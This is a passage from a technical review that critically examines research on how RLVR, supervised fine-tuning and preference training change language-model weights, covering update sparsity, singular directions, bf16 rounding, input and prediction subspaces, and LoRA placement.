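| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT, giving DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.8 |
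| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, five runs | 36.3 to 53.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, giving Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | 0.6 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | RLVR | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, two runs | 79.7 and 79.9 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR | 91.7 |

A sparse update can still have many directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. This isn't very informative, because a matrix with nonzero entries scattered at random almost always has full rank, however unevenly its energy is distributed. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a typical RLVR update as having one singular value well above the rest, which decline slowly and almost linearly.

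### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu and colleagues point out that the software keeps its optimiser states in 32 bits. They argue that rounding alone therefore can't explain the sparsity, and that some persistent preference must determine which weights move far enough to show. But the random-walk calculation above suggests that small movements can stay hidden without such a preference. Comparing where different runs make their changes gives better evidence for a persistent preference.

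They compared which entries in layer 13 changed across five RLVR runs that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of entries changed in both runs divided by the number changed in at least one. The average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. In the query matrix, roughly 73 percent of the entries changed in one run were also changed in another, compared with 60 percent expected by chance.

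The chance figure is accurate only if every entry is equally likely to change. But small updates are more likely to survive rounding in small entries than in large ones, and all five runs started from the same weights. Rounding would therefore produce some agreement between runs even if the underlying updates were unrelated. A fairer baseline would compare entries of similar size.

The visible changes also form stripes, which are harder to explain by rounding. Some whole rows of the query, key and value matrices changed more than others, as did some whole columns of the attention output matrix. Rounding would produce stripes only if the base weights in some rows or columns were generally smaller. These rows and columns correspond to coordinates inside the attention heads, not the residual stream. Zhu and colleagues found a much weaker pattern along the residual-stream side of the query and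 output matrices. The stripes are therefore some evidence that RLVR changes particular heads and parts of heads more than others, but they are little evidence of which residual-stream directions it changes.

### The theory and what it proves

Zhu and colleagues explain these patterns with three "gates": a limit on how far each update can change the model's outputs, the geometry of the pretrained weights, and numerical precision.

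The limit on the outputs uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. RLVR trains the model on its own answers, and most algorithms also restrict how much a token's probability can change in one update. Zhu and colleagues argue that each update therefore keeps the output distribution within a small KL divergence K of the previous one, even when the objective has no explicit KL penalty. If Δ is the change in the parameters, then

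$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}\,(1 + o(1)),$$

where the last factor approaches 1 as K shrinks. The constant μ is a lower bound on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the output distribution responds when the parameters move. The proof assumes that the log-probabilities are smooth, that K is small, and that μ is above zero in every direction the update uses. The assumption about μ is demanding. A large network probably has many directions in which its parameters can move with almost no effect on the output, and if an update uses them, μ is tiny and the bound allows a large change.

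For the geometry, Zhu and colleagues derive a similar limit on the update to each matrix and combine it with standard results about singular values and vectors:

$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}, \qquad |\sigma_i(W+\Delta W) - \sigma_i(W)| \le \|\Delta W\|_2 .$$

Here ‖ΔW‖₂ is the update's largest singular value, and θ_max is the largest angle between the subspaces spanned by the top k singular vectors before and after the update. The bound on the angle is Wedin's theorem, which Xie and Alanwar found too loose to be useful on real language models.

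These inequalities hold for any update of the same size, including one from supervised fine-tuning. They limit only how far the weights move, not in which direction. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the theory to models that learn from a teacher's feedback on their own outputs. It presents the geometry as the reason that RLVR updates are "off-principal rather than merely small". The proofs support only the claim that the updates are small, and only for a single step, whereas a full run has hundreds or thousands.

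The argument about direction is less formal. A fixed limit on KL divergence allows larger steps in directions where the model's outputs are less sensitive, which Zhu and colleagues call directions of low curvature. If the strongest singular directions have high curvature, training should tend to avoid them. This is plausible but needs testing, and Zhu and colleagues note that measuring the curvature directly would take too much computation for large reasoning models.

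The last part of the theory concerns numerical precision. A weight stored in bf16 changes only if training moves it by more than about half the gap between neighboring bf16 values, so weights that move only slightly look untouched. Zhu and colleagues think this rounding makes the preference visible but does not cause it.

### Tests on singular directions

Zhu and colleagues measured how much the singular values changed relative to their original size and how far the top singular subspaces rotated. RLVR left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the subspaces only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. These results held for models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Models trained as agents and models trained with DPO also showed small changes like those from RLVR.

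The formulas in the previous section showed that any small update should hardly change the singular values. Stability is therefore evidence of avoidance only if RLVR changes them less than a random update of the same size would. Some of the same researchers later made this comparison in *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026). They calculated how much of an update's energy changes the singular values to first order, and divided it by the amount expected from a random direction. In a long RLVR run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this ratio averaged between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, so RLVR changed the singular values slightly more than a random update would have. The paper reports "no strong additional suppression" of such changes.

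For the supervised fine-tuning that had produced the starting model, the ratio was between 89 and 1,364. Because the ratio corrects for the size of the update, this is good evidence that the two updates differed in direction, and that the supervised one was much further from random. But the measure covers all the singular values, so the result doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning targets the strongest directions in particular. The difference may also have a cause other than the objective. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every singular value of a matrix, so a long run with strong weight decay could also have a high ratio.

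*ISO* also tests whether RLVR needs to change the singular values at all. Zhu and colleagues restored the original values after training but kept the new singular vectors, which preserved most of the gains. This is unsurprising, since the values had barely moved. A more informative experiment fixed the singular values from the start and trained only the vectors. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gave an average score of 29.4 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 29.6 when the singular values could also change. Training only the singular values brought limited improvement.

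These results don't directly settle whether RLVR avoids the strongest directions. An update could leave the singular values unchanged and still act mostly within the subspace spanned by the top singular vectors, by mixing those vectors with one another. The rotation measurements don't rule this out, because mixing within the subspace doesn't rotate the subspace. A direct test would divide the share of the update's energy inside the top singular subspaces by the share expected by chance, but *The Path Not Taken* doesn't report this ratio.

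### Tests on individual entries

Instead, Zhu and colleagues use principal weights, which are individual matrix entries. To find them, they keep only the top k singular components of the base matrix,

$$W^{(k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

and select the entries with the largest absolute values in W⁽ᵏ⁾. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights sharply damages reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues use them as a stand-in for directions of high curvature.

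The entries that RLVR visibly changed included fewer principal weights and more low-magnitude weights than a random selection would have. The overlap with principal weights dropped further when Zhu and colleagues excluded those that also had a low magnitude. They conclude that RLVR avoids the principal weights.

But rounding could produce the same pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, and a larger weight needs a larger change before its stored bf16 value changes. A change of 0.0001 always shows in a weight of 0.01, where the bf16 spacing is about 0.00006, but not always in a weight of 0.1, where the spacing is about 0.0005. If RLVR moved every weight by 0.0001, it would therefore appear to avoid the large ones. Distinguishing avoidance from rounding would require the 32-bit weights, or a comparison between principal and other weights of the same magnitude.

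Even a genuine tendency to avoid principal weights wouldn't show that an update avoids the principal directions. Take a base matrix with a single singular component, whose input and output directions are both (0.8, 0.6), and an update that leaves the largest entry alone:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}6.4 & 4.8\\ 4.8 & 3.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

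If the top quarter of the entries count as principal, the update leaves the principal weight unchanged. Yet 58 percent of the update's energy lies along W's singular component, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Rotating the coordinates so that the singular directions become the axes turns W into a matrix with 10 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The same update then has 58 percent of its energy in the principal entry. The rotation changes how much the update overlaps with the principal weights without changing its relation to the singular directions.

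The same distinction affects the test that Zhu and colleagues present as causal. They changed the coordinates inside the attention heads of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In layer 25 they rotated the heads' internal space in the value matrix and made the matching rotation in the attention output matrix, so the two cancelled. In layer 20 they also reordered the heads. They then trained the altered model and compared the positions of its visible weight changes with those from a run on the original. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but remained high in the others. Zhu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates.

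However, the rotation leaves the singular values unchanged and rotates the singular vectors along with the coordinates. With plain gradient descent, the update would rotate in the same way, so it would have the same effect on the model and the same alignment with the singular directions, but its large entries would be in different places. Reordering the heads also moves their weights to new positions. We should therefore expect the overlap to collapse whether or not RLVR avoids the strongest directions. Adam complicates this because it rescales each entry separately, which makes learning depend somewhat on the coordinates. Rotating the altered model's update back before comparing it with the original would show how much had changed beyond the rotation itself.

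### Training only some of the weights

Zhu and colleagues also restricted RLVR to chosen weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and froze the rest. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights (%) | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50 | 55.4 | 56.9 |
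| Low-magnitude | 59 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74 | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the principal weights gave the worst results, about 1.5 points below training the same number of non-principal weights. The gap is probably more than noise, since in *ISO*, repeating a run with a different random seed changed the average score of a model of similar size by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. But the low-magnitude weights, which can be selected without computing singular vectors, did better than the non-principal ones both times, though there were slightly more of them. Magnitude may therefore explain much of the result. Rounding hides more of the changes to large weights when the model runs, so training only the principal weights should also change its outputs more slowly, as Zhu and colleagues observed.

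Zhu and colleagues' experiment with PiSSA is a better test of singular directions. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that initializes its two thin matrices from the base matrix's top singular components, so that training changes those components directly. If RLVR works best away from the strongest directions, PiSSA should have no advantage over ordinary LoRA. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at three ranks and three learning rates, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at rank 64. PiSSA brought no clear gain, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier than LoRA's.

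The lack of a gain fits the theory. The collapses are harder to interpret, because equal learning rates don't produce equal changes to the full weight matrix. In LoRA, one of the thin matrices starts at zero, whereas in PiSSA both start with values taken from the strongest components, so the same change to either can have a larger effect on their product. PiSSA may have collapsed because its steps were too large, whatever their direction. Matching the size of the updates would help to show whether size or direction caused the collapses.

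### Whether the comparisons were matched

Most comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR use released models that differ in several ways at once. In the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and the 8-billion-parameter pair used for the spectral tests, RLVR started from the supervised fine-tuned model, so the two kinds of training had different starting points as well as different data. The Qwen3-14B pair is better matched, since both models started from the same base, trained on mathematics and reached similar mathematics scores. But Zhu and colleagues didn't match the learning rates or the sizes of the updates. Rotation and changes in singular values both tend to grow with the size of the update, so a larger supervised update could explain the difference even in this pair.

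Mukherjee and colleagues give further reason to doubt that the training objective is what matters. When they used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, 91.2 percent of the parameters stayed the same. In two DPO models trained on data unlike their own outputs, only 6.8 and 7.7 percent did. They conclude that sparsity depends mainly on how close the training data is to what the model already produces. Removing the explicit KL penalty from a reinforcement learning run lowered the share of unchanged parameters only from 69.8 to 68.8 percent. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' argument that the limit exists without a penalty, but the results for the model's own answers and for DPO suggest that reinforcement learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sparse update.

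*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in other model families, including IBM's Granite. Reinforcement learning changed about 5 percent of the parameters, while mid-training, an intermediate stage of further training on about 27 billion tokens, changed more than 90 percent. This replicates the sparsity of reinforcement learning but doesn't isolate its cause, because the two stages also differed greatly in their data. The reinforcement learning changes had the same footprint whether or not mid-training had come first. This might reflect a lasting preference in the model, or it might reflect rounding, if mid-training left most large weights large and most small weights small.

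The learning rate is especially hard to separate from the method. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs lower rates than supervised fine-tuning, and in their reinforcement learning experiments, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. A comparison at each method's usual settings therefore includes the effect of the learning rate. To remove this effect, one could run supervised fine-tuning at the lower rate from the same base model, stop when its update is as large as the RLVR update, and compare the two in 32-bit precision.

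## Alignment updates compared with what each layer reads and what the model predicts

The singular vectors of a weight matrix describe its response to every possible input, including inputs that the model never produces. Ruscio, Khedouri and Thompson (2026), in *Where Pretraining writes and Alignment reads*, therefore also compared alignment updates with the directions along which each layer's inputs vary most and those to which the unembedding responds most strongly. They found that updates to the query and key matrices lean towards the layer's main input directions, while updates to the write matrices barely lean towards the directions that most affect predictions, and they interpreted this asymmetry as a trace of alignment.

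In the revised version of the paper, *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson reach a different conclusion. They find the same asymmetry in training unrelated to alignment, and they attribute it to how gradients add up, the optimiser and the training stage.

### The two reference subspaces

Each layer has its own principal input subspace, spanned by the 50 directions along which its inputs vary most. Ruscio and Thompson record these inputs after normalisation, which avoids distortion from the learned scaling factors. All layers share one prediction subspace, spanned by the 50 leading input-side singular vectors of the unembedding.

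The relative subspace fraction (RSF) is the share of an update's energy that lies in one of these subspaces, divided by the share expected by chance. For a 50-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream, an RSF of 2 means that only 2.4 percent of the energy lies in the subspace, and the largest possible RSF is 4,096/50, or about 82.

The prediction subspace is the less satisfactory of the two references. Its directions are those that change the logits most, but adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A direction that mostly does this would rank high but have little effect on the model's predictions. The subspace is also defined for the final residual stream, and Ruscio and Thompson note that earlier layers share its coordinates only approximately.

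### Fourteen aligned models and their base models

Ruscio and Thompson subtracted the weights of seven base models from those of 14 aligned versions. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Developers had trained the aligned versions with SFT, DPO or ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. The table gives the average RSF. The last column uses the main directions in which the aligned model's final-layer activations differ from the base model's.

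| Update to | Input subspace | Prediction subspace | Behaviour subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Attention output and MLP down projections | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Only the value of 2.08 stands out, and in a model with 4,096 dimensions it corresponds to about 2.5 percent of the update's energy. The write updates overlap with the prediction subspace at close to the chance level, and slightly more with the input subspace. The asymmetry therefore comes mostly from the query and key matrices. Values in the behaviour subspace are also low, even though the update itself produced the activation difference that defines those directions.

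The 14 values for the query and key matrices range from 1.22 to 3.14. The lowest and highest both come from versions of Mistral-7B, one trained with ORPO and the other with DPO. The values aren't independent. Tulu-3-8B, for example, has an RSF of 2.17 after SFT and 2.18 after DPO, because most of its difference from the base model arose during SFT. To allow for this, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the results for each base model and tested the seven averages. In all seven, the read updates favoured the input subspace over the other references. The p-value of 0.008 is the smallest possible with seven averages, since the probability that all seven would agree by chance is 1/128.

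Subtracting the SFT model from the DPO model isolates the weight change from preference training. In OLMo-2-7B, the DPO step alone has an RSF of 2.67 for the query and key matrices in the input subspace, compared with 1.70 for the full difference from the base model. The corresponding RSF for the DPO step in Tulu-3-8B is 2.08, so DPO produces the pattern too. The OLMo DPO step also has an RSF of 1.29 in the prediction subspace for both read and write matrices, higher than in most of the other comparisons.

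The finding holds under several changes to the method. Using 32 or 64 directions instead of 50 changes the RSF only moderately. For Mistral-7B after SFT, it is 2.78 with 32 directions, 2.59 with 50, and 2.45 with 64. Replacing Wikipedia with web text or instruction data raises the RSF in all three models tested, from 3.36 to as much as 4.21 in Llama-3-8B. Taking the activations from the aligned model instead of the base model changes the RSF by less than 0.07, because the two models' input subspaces largely overlap.

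The exact values are less reliable than the direction of the effect. Three separate runs of the analysis on the same Mistral model and the same kind of text gave 2.59, 2.22 and 1.77. The intervals that Ruscio and Thompson report for the highest and lowest values, 2.34 to 2.85 and 1.65 to 1.93, don't overlap. These intervals reflect only the variation between layers, so they understate the uncertainty. No other group seems to have replicated the measurements yet. None of the 14 comparisons isolates RLVR, so we don't know whether the updates discussed in the previous section show an effect in the same direction.

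### How gradients pass on directions

The explanation rests on the identity introduced earlier, that a gradient is the sum over tokens of δₜaₜᵀ, where aₜ is the activation that enters the matrix and δₜ is the upstream gradient, which arrives from the loss. Plain gradient descent subtracts this sum, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the weights. To find the resulting update's energy along an input direction q of length one, apply the update to q and take the squared length:

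$$\|\Delta W q\|^2 = \eta^2 \sum_t\sum_s (\delta_t^\top \delta_s)(a_t^\top q)(a_s^\top q).$$

If the upstream gradients of different tokens are unrelated, the terms with t ≠ s average out to zero. What remains is

$$\eta^2 \sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2 (a_t^\top q)^2,$$

so each input direction receives energy roughly in proportion to how strongly the activations vary along it. The same argument on the output side gives a sum of ‖aₜ‖²(δₜᵀr)² for an output direction r, which depends on how the upstream gradients vary.

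Take two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (3, −1) and upstream gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving out the learning rate and the sign, the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 3 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand column of the update matrix has 18 of the matrix's 20 units of energy, so 90 percent of the update's energy lies along the first input direction, the same share as for the activations. Each row has an energy of 10, so the update has no preferred output direction, and neither do the upstream gradients.

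A read matrix takes its input from the residual stream, so the activations there set the input directions of its update. These activations depend on the model and the text, and are much the same across objectives when the training text is similar. A write matrix sends its output to the residual stream, so the upstream gradients set the output directions of its update, and those gradients depend on the loss.

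In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) had already used this identity to study how a language model stores a new fact in its MLP layers. They proved that the gradient from a prompt of n tokens has rank at most n. When they trained a model to give a new answer to a prompt, the gradient of the MLP's input matrix added or subtracted copies of the layer's input vectors. The gradient of the down projection shifted the layer's output towards the vector for the new answer. They call this mechanism "imprint and shift".

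The shift follows from the loss function. At the end of the model, the upstream gradient under next-token prediction is

$$\delta = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y,$$

where wₖ is the unembedding vector of token k, pₖ is the probability the model gives it, and y is the correct token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, a training step pushes the stream along w_y with a weight of 0.8 and away from all the other tokens' vectors with weights that add up to 0.8. Katz and colleagues point out that the residual connections carry this vector back to the earlier layers, where it forms part of every MLP gradient.

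Write updates need not lie in the prediction subspace. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the unembedding vectors usually span the whole stream, and any update can then be written as a combination of them. Whether the gradients fall disproportionately along the 50 strongest directions is an empirical question.

One of Ruscio and Thompson's results doesn't fit this account well. The value matrix multiplies the same vectors as the query and key matrices, so its updates should align equally with the input subspace. But in Llama-3-8B after SFT, its RSF is 1.37, while the query and key matrices average 3.14. The value matrix's RSF is also lower in most of the other models. The upstream gradients, or the way the optimiser rescales them, must therefore affect the input side as well.

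### Three kinds of training from one starting point

If the activations give read updates their direction, the objective shouldn't matter much. Ruscio and Thompson tested this with Pythia-410M, a small open model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They gave the finished model 64 steps of SFT, then trained three copies for 128 steps each with the same optimiser, batch size and learning rate. One copy continued pretraining on Wikipedia text, another had SFT on preferred responses, and the last had DPO on pairs of responses. They repeated all of this with three random seeds.

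At the probed layers, the query and key updates had an RSF of 6.7 in the input subspace under continued pretraining, 3.0 under SFT and 3.1 under DPO. The write updates had an RSF of 1.42 in the prediction subspace under all three. The pattern that had looked like a trace of alignment was therefore just as clear under continued pretraining, which involves no alignment.

The higher value for continued pretraining may be an artefact, because that copy was trained on the same kind of text that Ruscio and Thompson used to compute the input subspace. The DPO run is also a weak test of preference training. On held-out pairs, it increased the model's preference for the better response in only 46 to 55 percent of cases, which is about chance. The run shows which way DPO gradients push the weights at the start of training, but a run that changed the model's preferences might have moved the weights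 in a different direction overall.

Ordinary pretraining provides a check that doesn't depend on these short runs. Between steps 128,000 and 143,000, the last stretch of Pythia-410M's pretraining, changes to the query and key matrices had an average RSF of 3.30 in the input subspace. That subspace held 16 percent of the changes' energy, compared with the 4.9 percent expected by chance in a stream of 1,024 dimensions. Random subspaces of the same size gave an RSF of 1.003. The RSF was much higher for the query matrices (5.04) than for the key matrices (1.57).

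### What the optimiser removes

In trained models, the activations are far more concentrated than the updates. At one layer of Mistral-7B, the top 50 input directions account for 47 percent of the activation variance. The SFT update has 1.6 percent of its energy in those directions, just above the 1.2 percent expected by chance. If its energy were distributed like the activation variance, that share would be 47 percent and the RSF would be about 38. In six aligned models, the leading directions' share of the update was 12 to 29 times smaller than their share of the variance.

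*Where Pretraining writes and Alignment reads* interprets this shortfall as a sign that alignment pushes against the dominant activation patterns, but the measurements in the revised paper point to a more ordinary cause. During the three Pythia runs, Ruscio and Thompson computed the RSF in the input subspace at successive stages of converting the gradient into an update.

| Query and key matrices | Continued pretraining | SFT | DPO |
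|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 10.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Raw gradient after shuffling the tokens | 9.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| One step of the Adam optimiser | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Total update | 6.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Sum of the gradients without Adam's rescaling | 10.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Under continued pretraining, the share of the raw gradient in the top 50 directions almost exactly matches their share of the variance, with a ratio of 1.01. Shuffling the tokens so that each upstream gradient is paired with a different token's activation hardly changes the RSF, which supports the assumption that upstream gradients and activations are nearly unrelated. Adam reduces the concentration by about half when it converts the gradient into a step.

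Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so that large and small entries change by similar amounts. On the first step, this leaves little more than the signs. The gradient in the two-token example then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has half its energy along each input direction. The 90 percent concentration is gone. The outcome depends on the coordinates, however. If the dominant activation direction were spread evenly over both coordinates, the gradient might be

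$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

and taking the signs would raise the concentration from 90 to 100 percent. That Adam reduces concentration in practice is therefore a fact about how real activations sit in their coordinates, and it may not hold to the same degree in every model.

Adam's rescaling accounts for only part of the shortfall in the larger models. In the Pythia runs, its steps gave the leading directions 64 percent of their share of the variance under continued pretraining and 31 percent under SFT and DPO. Those are reductions by factors of about 1.6 and 3.2, compared with 12 to 29 in the released models. Ruscio and Thompson attribute the rest to the same effect accumulating over longer training, which they didn't measure. In their own runs, the total update after many steps was about as concentrated as a single step, so the effect didn't accumulate. Weight decay,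 which the Pythia runs didn't use, and the rounding of released models to bf16 could also contribute.

Cancellation between tokens doesn't explain why the leading directions receive less of the update. It would if the contributions of different tokens cancelled more strongly along those directions. Ruscio and Thompson measured coherence, which is the size of the summed gradient divided by the sum of the sizes of the individual contributions, and found that it was the same inside the input subspace as outside it. Cancellation therefore shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. Coherence was between 0.06 and 0.09 in every run, so more than 90 percent cancels. That amount is unremarkable, since 512 unrelated contributions of equal size would have a coherence of 1/√512, or about 0.044.

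### When the write matrices acquire their geometry

The write updates may have low RSF in the prediction subspace because alignment gives the write matrices gradients with little structure. *Where Pretraining writes and Alignment reads* similarly argues that next-token prediction organises the write matrices during pretraining by pulling the model's prediction for each example sharply towards a single correct token, while alignment objectives add little such structure. SFT fits this argument poorly because it uses the same loss as pretraining.

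Direct measurements of the upstream gradients contradict it. In OLMo-2-1B, 50 of the 2,048 directions accounted for between 41 and 59 percent of the gradients' variance in every setting, with the highest values under SFT. Under SFT and DPO, the overlap between these 50 directions and the prediction subspace was only 0.026 to 0.035, compared with 0.024 expected by chance, so the gradients were concentrated mostly outside the prediction subspace. Ordinary next-token prediction on general text gave an equally low overlap, so the objective can't explain the difference between pretraining and alignment here.

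To see whether timing explained the difference, Ruscio and Thompson followed Pythia-410M through pretraining. They measured the write matrices instead of their updates and recomputed the prediction subspace at each checkpoint. The RSF rose from 1.00 at step 16 to 1.05 at step 256 and 2.52 at step 1,000, then fell to 2.08 at step 4,000, 1.59 at step 16,000 and 1.30 at the final step, 143,000. The overlap of the upstream gradients with the prediction subspace also peaked at step 1,000, at 0.242 (five times chance), and ended at 0.105.

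The write matrices thus acquired most of their alignment with the prediction subspace in the first 1 percent of pretraining, when the gradients pointed into it. Because RSF is a share, its later decline may reflect energy the matrices gained in other directions rather than a loss of this structure. In OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B, another model with public checkpoints, RSF follows a similar but smaller rise and fall, ending at 1.03 and about 1.2.

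From this, Ruscio and Thompson conclude that the direction of write updates depends on the stage of training rather than the objective. Their evidence for the timing is good, but early training used only next-token prediction, so they can't tell whether another objective would have produced the same geometry then.

A counterexample also shows that a late objective can matter. E5-Mistral-7B is a version of Mistral-7B trained to produce text embeddings, which are vectors that are close together for texts with related meanings. Its training used InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. The model's write updates have an RSF of 1.71 in the prediction subspace, whereas the highest value among the 14 alignment updates is 1.21. Three other models trained with the same type of loss have values between 1.07 and 1.10, so the loss alone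 doesn't explain the result. The high value is particularly odd because a loss on embeddings doesn't involve the unembedding. Some directions with a strong effect on the logits may also matter for other reasons, in which case "prediction subspace" is a misleading name for them.

On the read side, the four contrastive models are similar to the others, with RSFs between 1.28 and 1.92 in the input subspace. For Mistral-7B, SFT gave a higher RSF than contrastive training (1.77 against 1.28), so the objective or the data affects how closely read updates align with the activations.

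### Edits along unembedding directions

Write updates mostly avoid the prediction subspace, but this doesn't make the directions of individual tokens unimportant to an aligned model. To test their effect, Ruscio and Thompson chose a set of target words, such as the names of capitals, continents and chemical elements, and averaged their unembedding vectors to get a direction u. In every layer, they then halved what the write matrices W contribute along u:

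$$W \leftarrow W - 0.5\,u u^\top W.$$

In two base models, the edit lowered the log-probability of the target words by 3.0 and 3.4 nats on average. A drop of 3 nats divides a probability by about 20. In six of eight aligned models, the drop was between 1.9 and 2.8 nats, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 11 percent on unrelated text. Random directions had almost no effect.

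The result shows that these directions still work after alignment. This is expected, because a token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the normalised final stream, so writing less along that vector lowers the logit directly. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how training produced the geometry.

Using the Pythia checkpoints, they split u into the part inside the prediction subspace, which holds 48 percent of its energy, and the part outside it, which holds 52 percent. They then rescaled each part to length one. As controls, they made edits along random directions, scaled to change each matrix by the same amount as the edit along u.

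| Direction of the edit | Change for target words (nats) | Perplexity on other text (ratio to unedited) |
|---|---|---|
| u | −3.8 to −4.1 | 1.31 to 1.65 |
| Part of u inside the prediction subspace | −3.0 to −3.6 | 1.93 to 3.03 |
| Part of u outside it | −1.3 to −1.5 | 1.00 |
| Random | −0.02 to −0.03 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Random, inside the prediction subspace | −0.02 to +0.01 | 1.00 to 1.02 |

The part inside the prediction subspace suppresses the target words more strongly than the part outside, but it doubles or triples perplexity on other text, while the part outside does no measurable damage. The damage probably occurs because the unembedding vectors of many words share a component, which the average retains, so reducing it affects all of those words. This helps explain how fine-tuning can change specific predictions while its write updates stay largely outside the prediction subspace.

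OLMo-2-7B after DPO is an exception, with a change of −0.03 nats. The SFT version of the same model responded normally, with a drop of 2.65 nats, although the DPO step between them was small. Ruscio and Thompson considered whether an unusually widespread change to the unembedding might be the cause, but the change in Tulu-3-8B was even more widespread and that model still responded. They leave the exception unexplained.

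Mistral-7B after SFT also responded weakly, with a drop of 0.9 nats. Its tokeniser splits 13 of the 32 target words into pieces, and when Ruscio and Thompson edited the model along the directions of single unsplit words, each word became less likely by 1.5 to 5.4 nats. This accounts for the SFT version's weak response. But the DPO and ORPO versions come from the same base model and had a response of about zero, so tokenisation probably doesn't fully explain the results.

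### Which matrices can carry the adaptation

Fine-tuning updates show the clearest directional pattern in the query and key matrices. To test whether this is where the model adapts, Ruscio and Thompson trained LoRA on one group of matrices at a time. They chose the ranks so that every version had the same number of trainable parameters, then measured how much each version reduced the loss on held-out SFT data.

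| Matrices trained | Reduction in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Query and key | 0.205 |
| Attention output and MLP down projection | 0.244 |
| Value and MLP input | 0.250 |
| All of these | 0.248 |

Training only the query and key matrices gave the smallest gain, 83 percent of that from training all the weights. Training either of the other groups alone worked as well as training everything. When only the write matrices could change, their update had an RSF of 1.14 to 1.15 in the prediction subspace, about the same as in ordinary alignment. So the direction of an update shows where training moves the weights when all of them can change, but the model can learn much the same thing without changing those weights.

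The test used two random seeds and measured only loss. Other studies found that the placement of updates can affect behaviour. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), researchers trained Qwen models for safety with LoRA on one MLP matrix at a time. Training the up projection, a read matrix, worked about as well as training the whole MLP, while training the down projection, a write matrix, was noticeably worse. The two have the same number of trainable parameters at a given rank, so capacity doesn't explain the gap. Ruscio and Thompson's write-only version also included the attention output matrix, which may have compensated for the weaker down projection.

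Earlier advice on where to place LoRA is inconsistent. *PLoP* (2025) summarises studies that favour attention, others in which the MLP sometimes does better, and one in which the best choice varied with the model and the task. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) examines hybrid models, which combine attention with another mechanism for processing sequences. Training only the attention matrices matched or exceeded broader placements with 5 to 10 times fewer parameters, even though the other mechanism matters more to these models' output.

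An update's effects also spread beyond the matrix that contains it. Ruscio and Thompson made edits of equal nominal strength to the read and write matrices of one layer, along the same direction. In later layers, the read edit changed attention scores 0.93 to 0.97 times as much as the write edit did. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) applied LoRA only to the query, key and value matrices, then intervened on each block's output to see which blocks carried the effect on predictions. The MLP blocks accounted for 58 percent of the measured effect, although fine-tuning hadn't changed their weights.

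## Fine-tuning compared with directions for toxicity, refusal and misalignment

The input subspace describes what a layer mostly receives, and the prediction subspace describes what the model can most easily predict. Neither corresponds to a behaviour a user would notice, so researchers have also computed directions for toxicity, truthfulness, refusal and several character traits, and compared them with what fine-tuning changes. They usually examine the activations as well as the weights, because a small weight update can cause a large shift in the residual stream by the last layer.

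### Computing a behaviour direction

Most studies use the difference of means introduced earlier. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, define a truthfulness direction at layer l as

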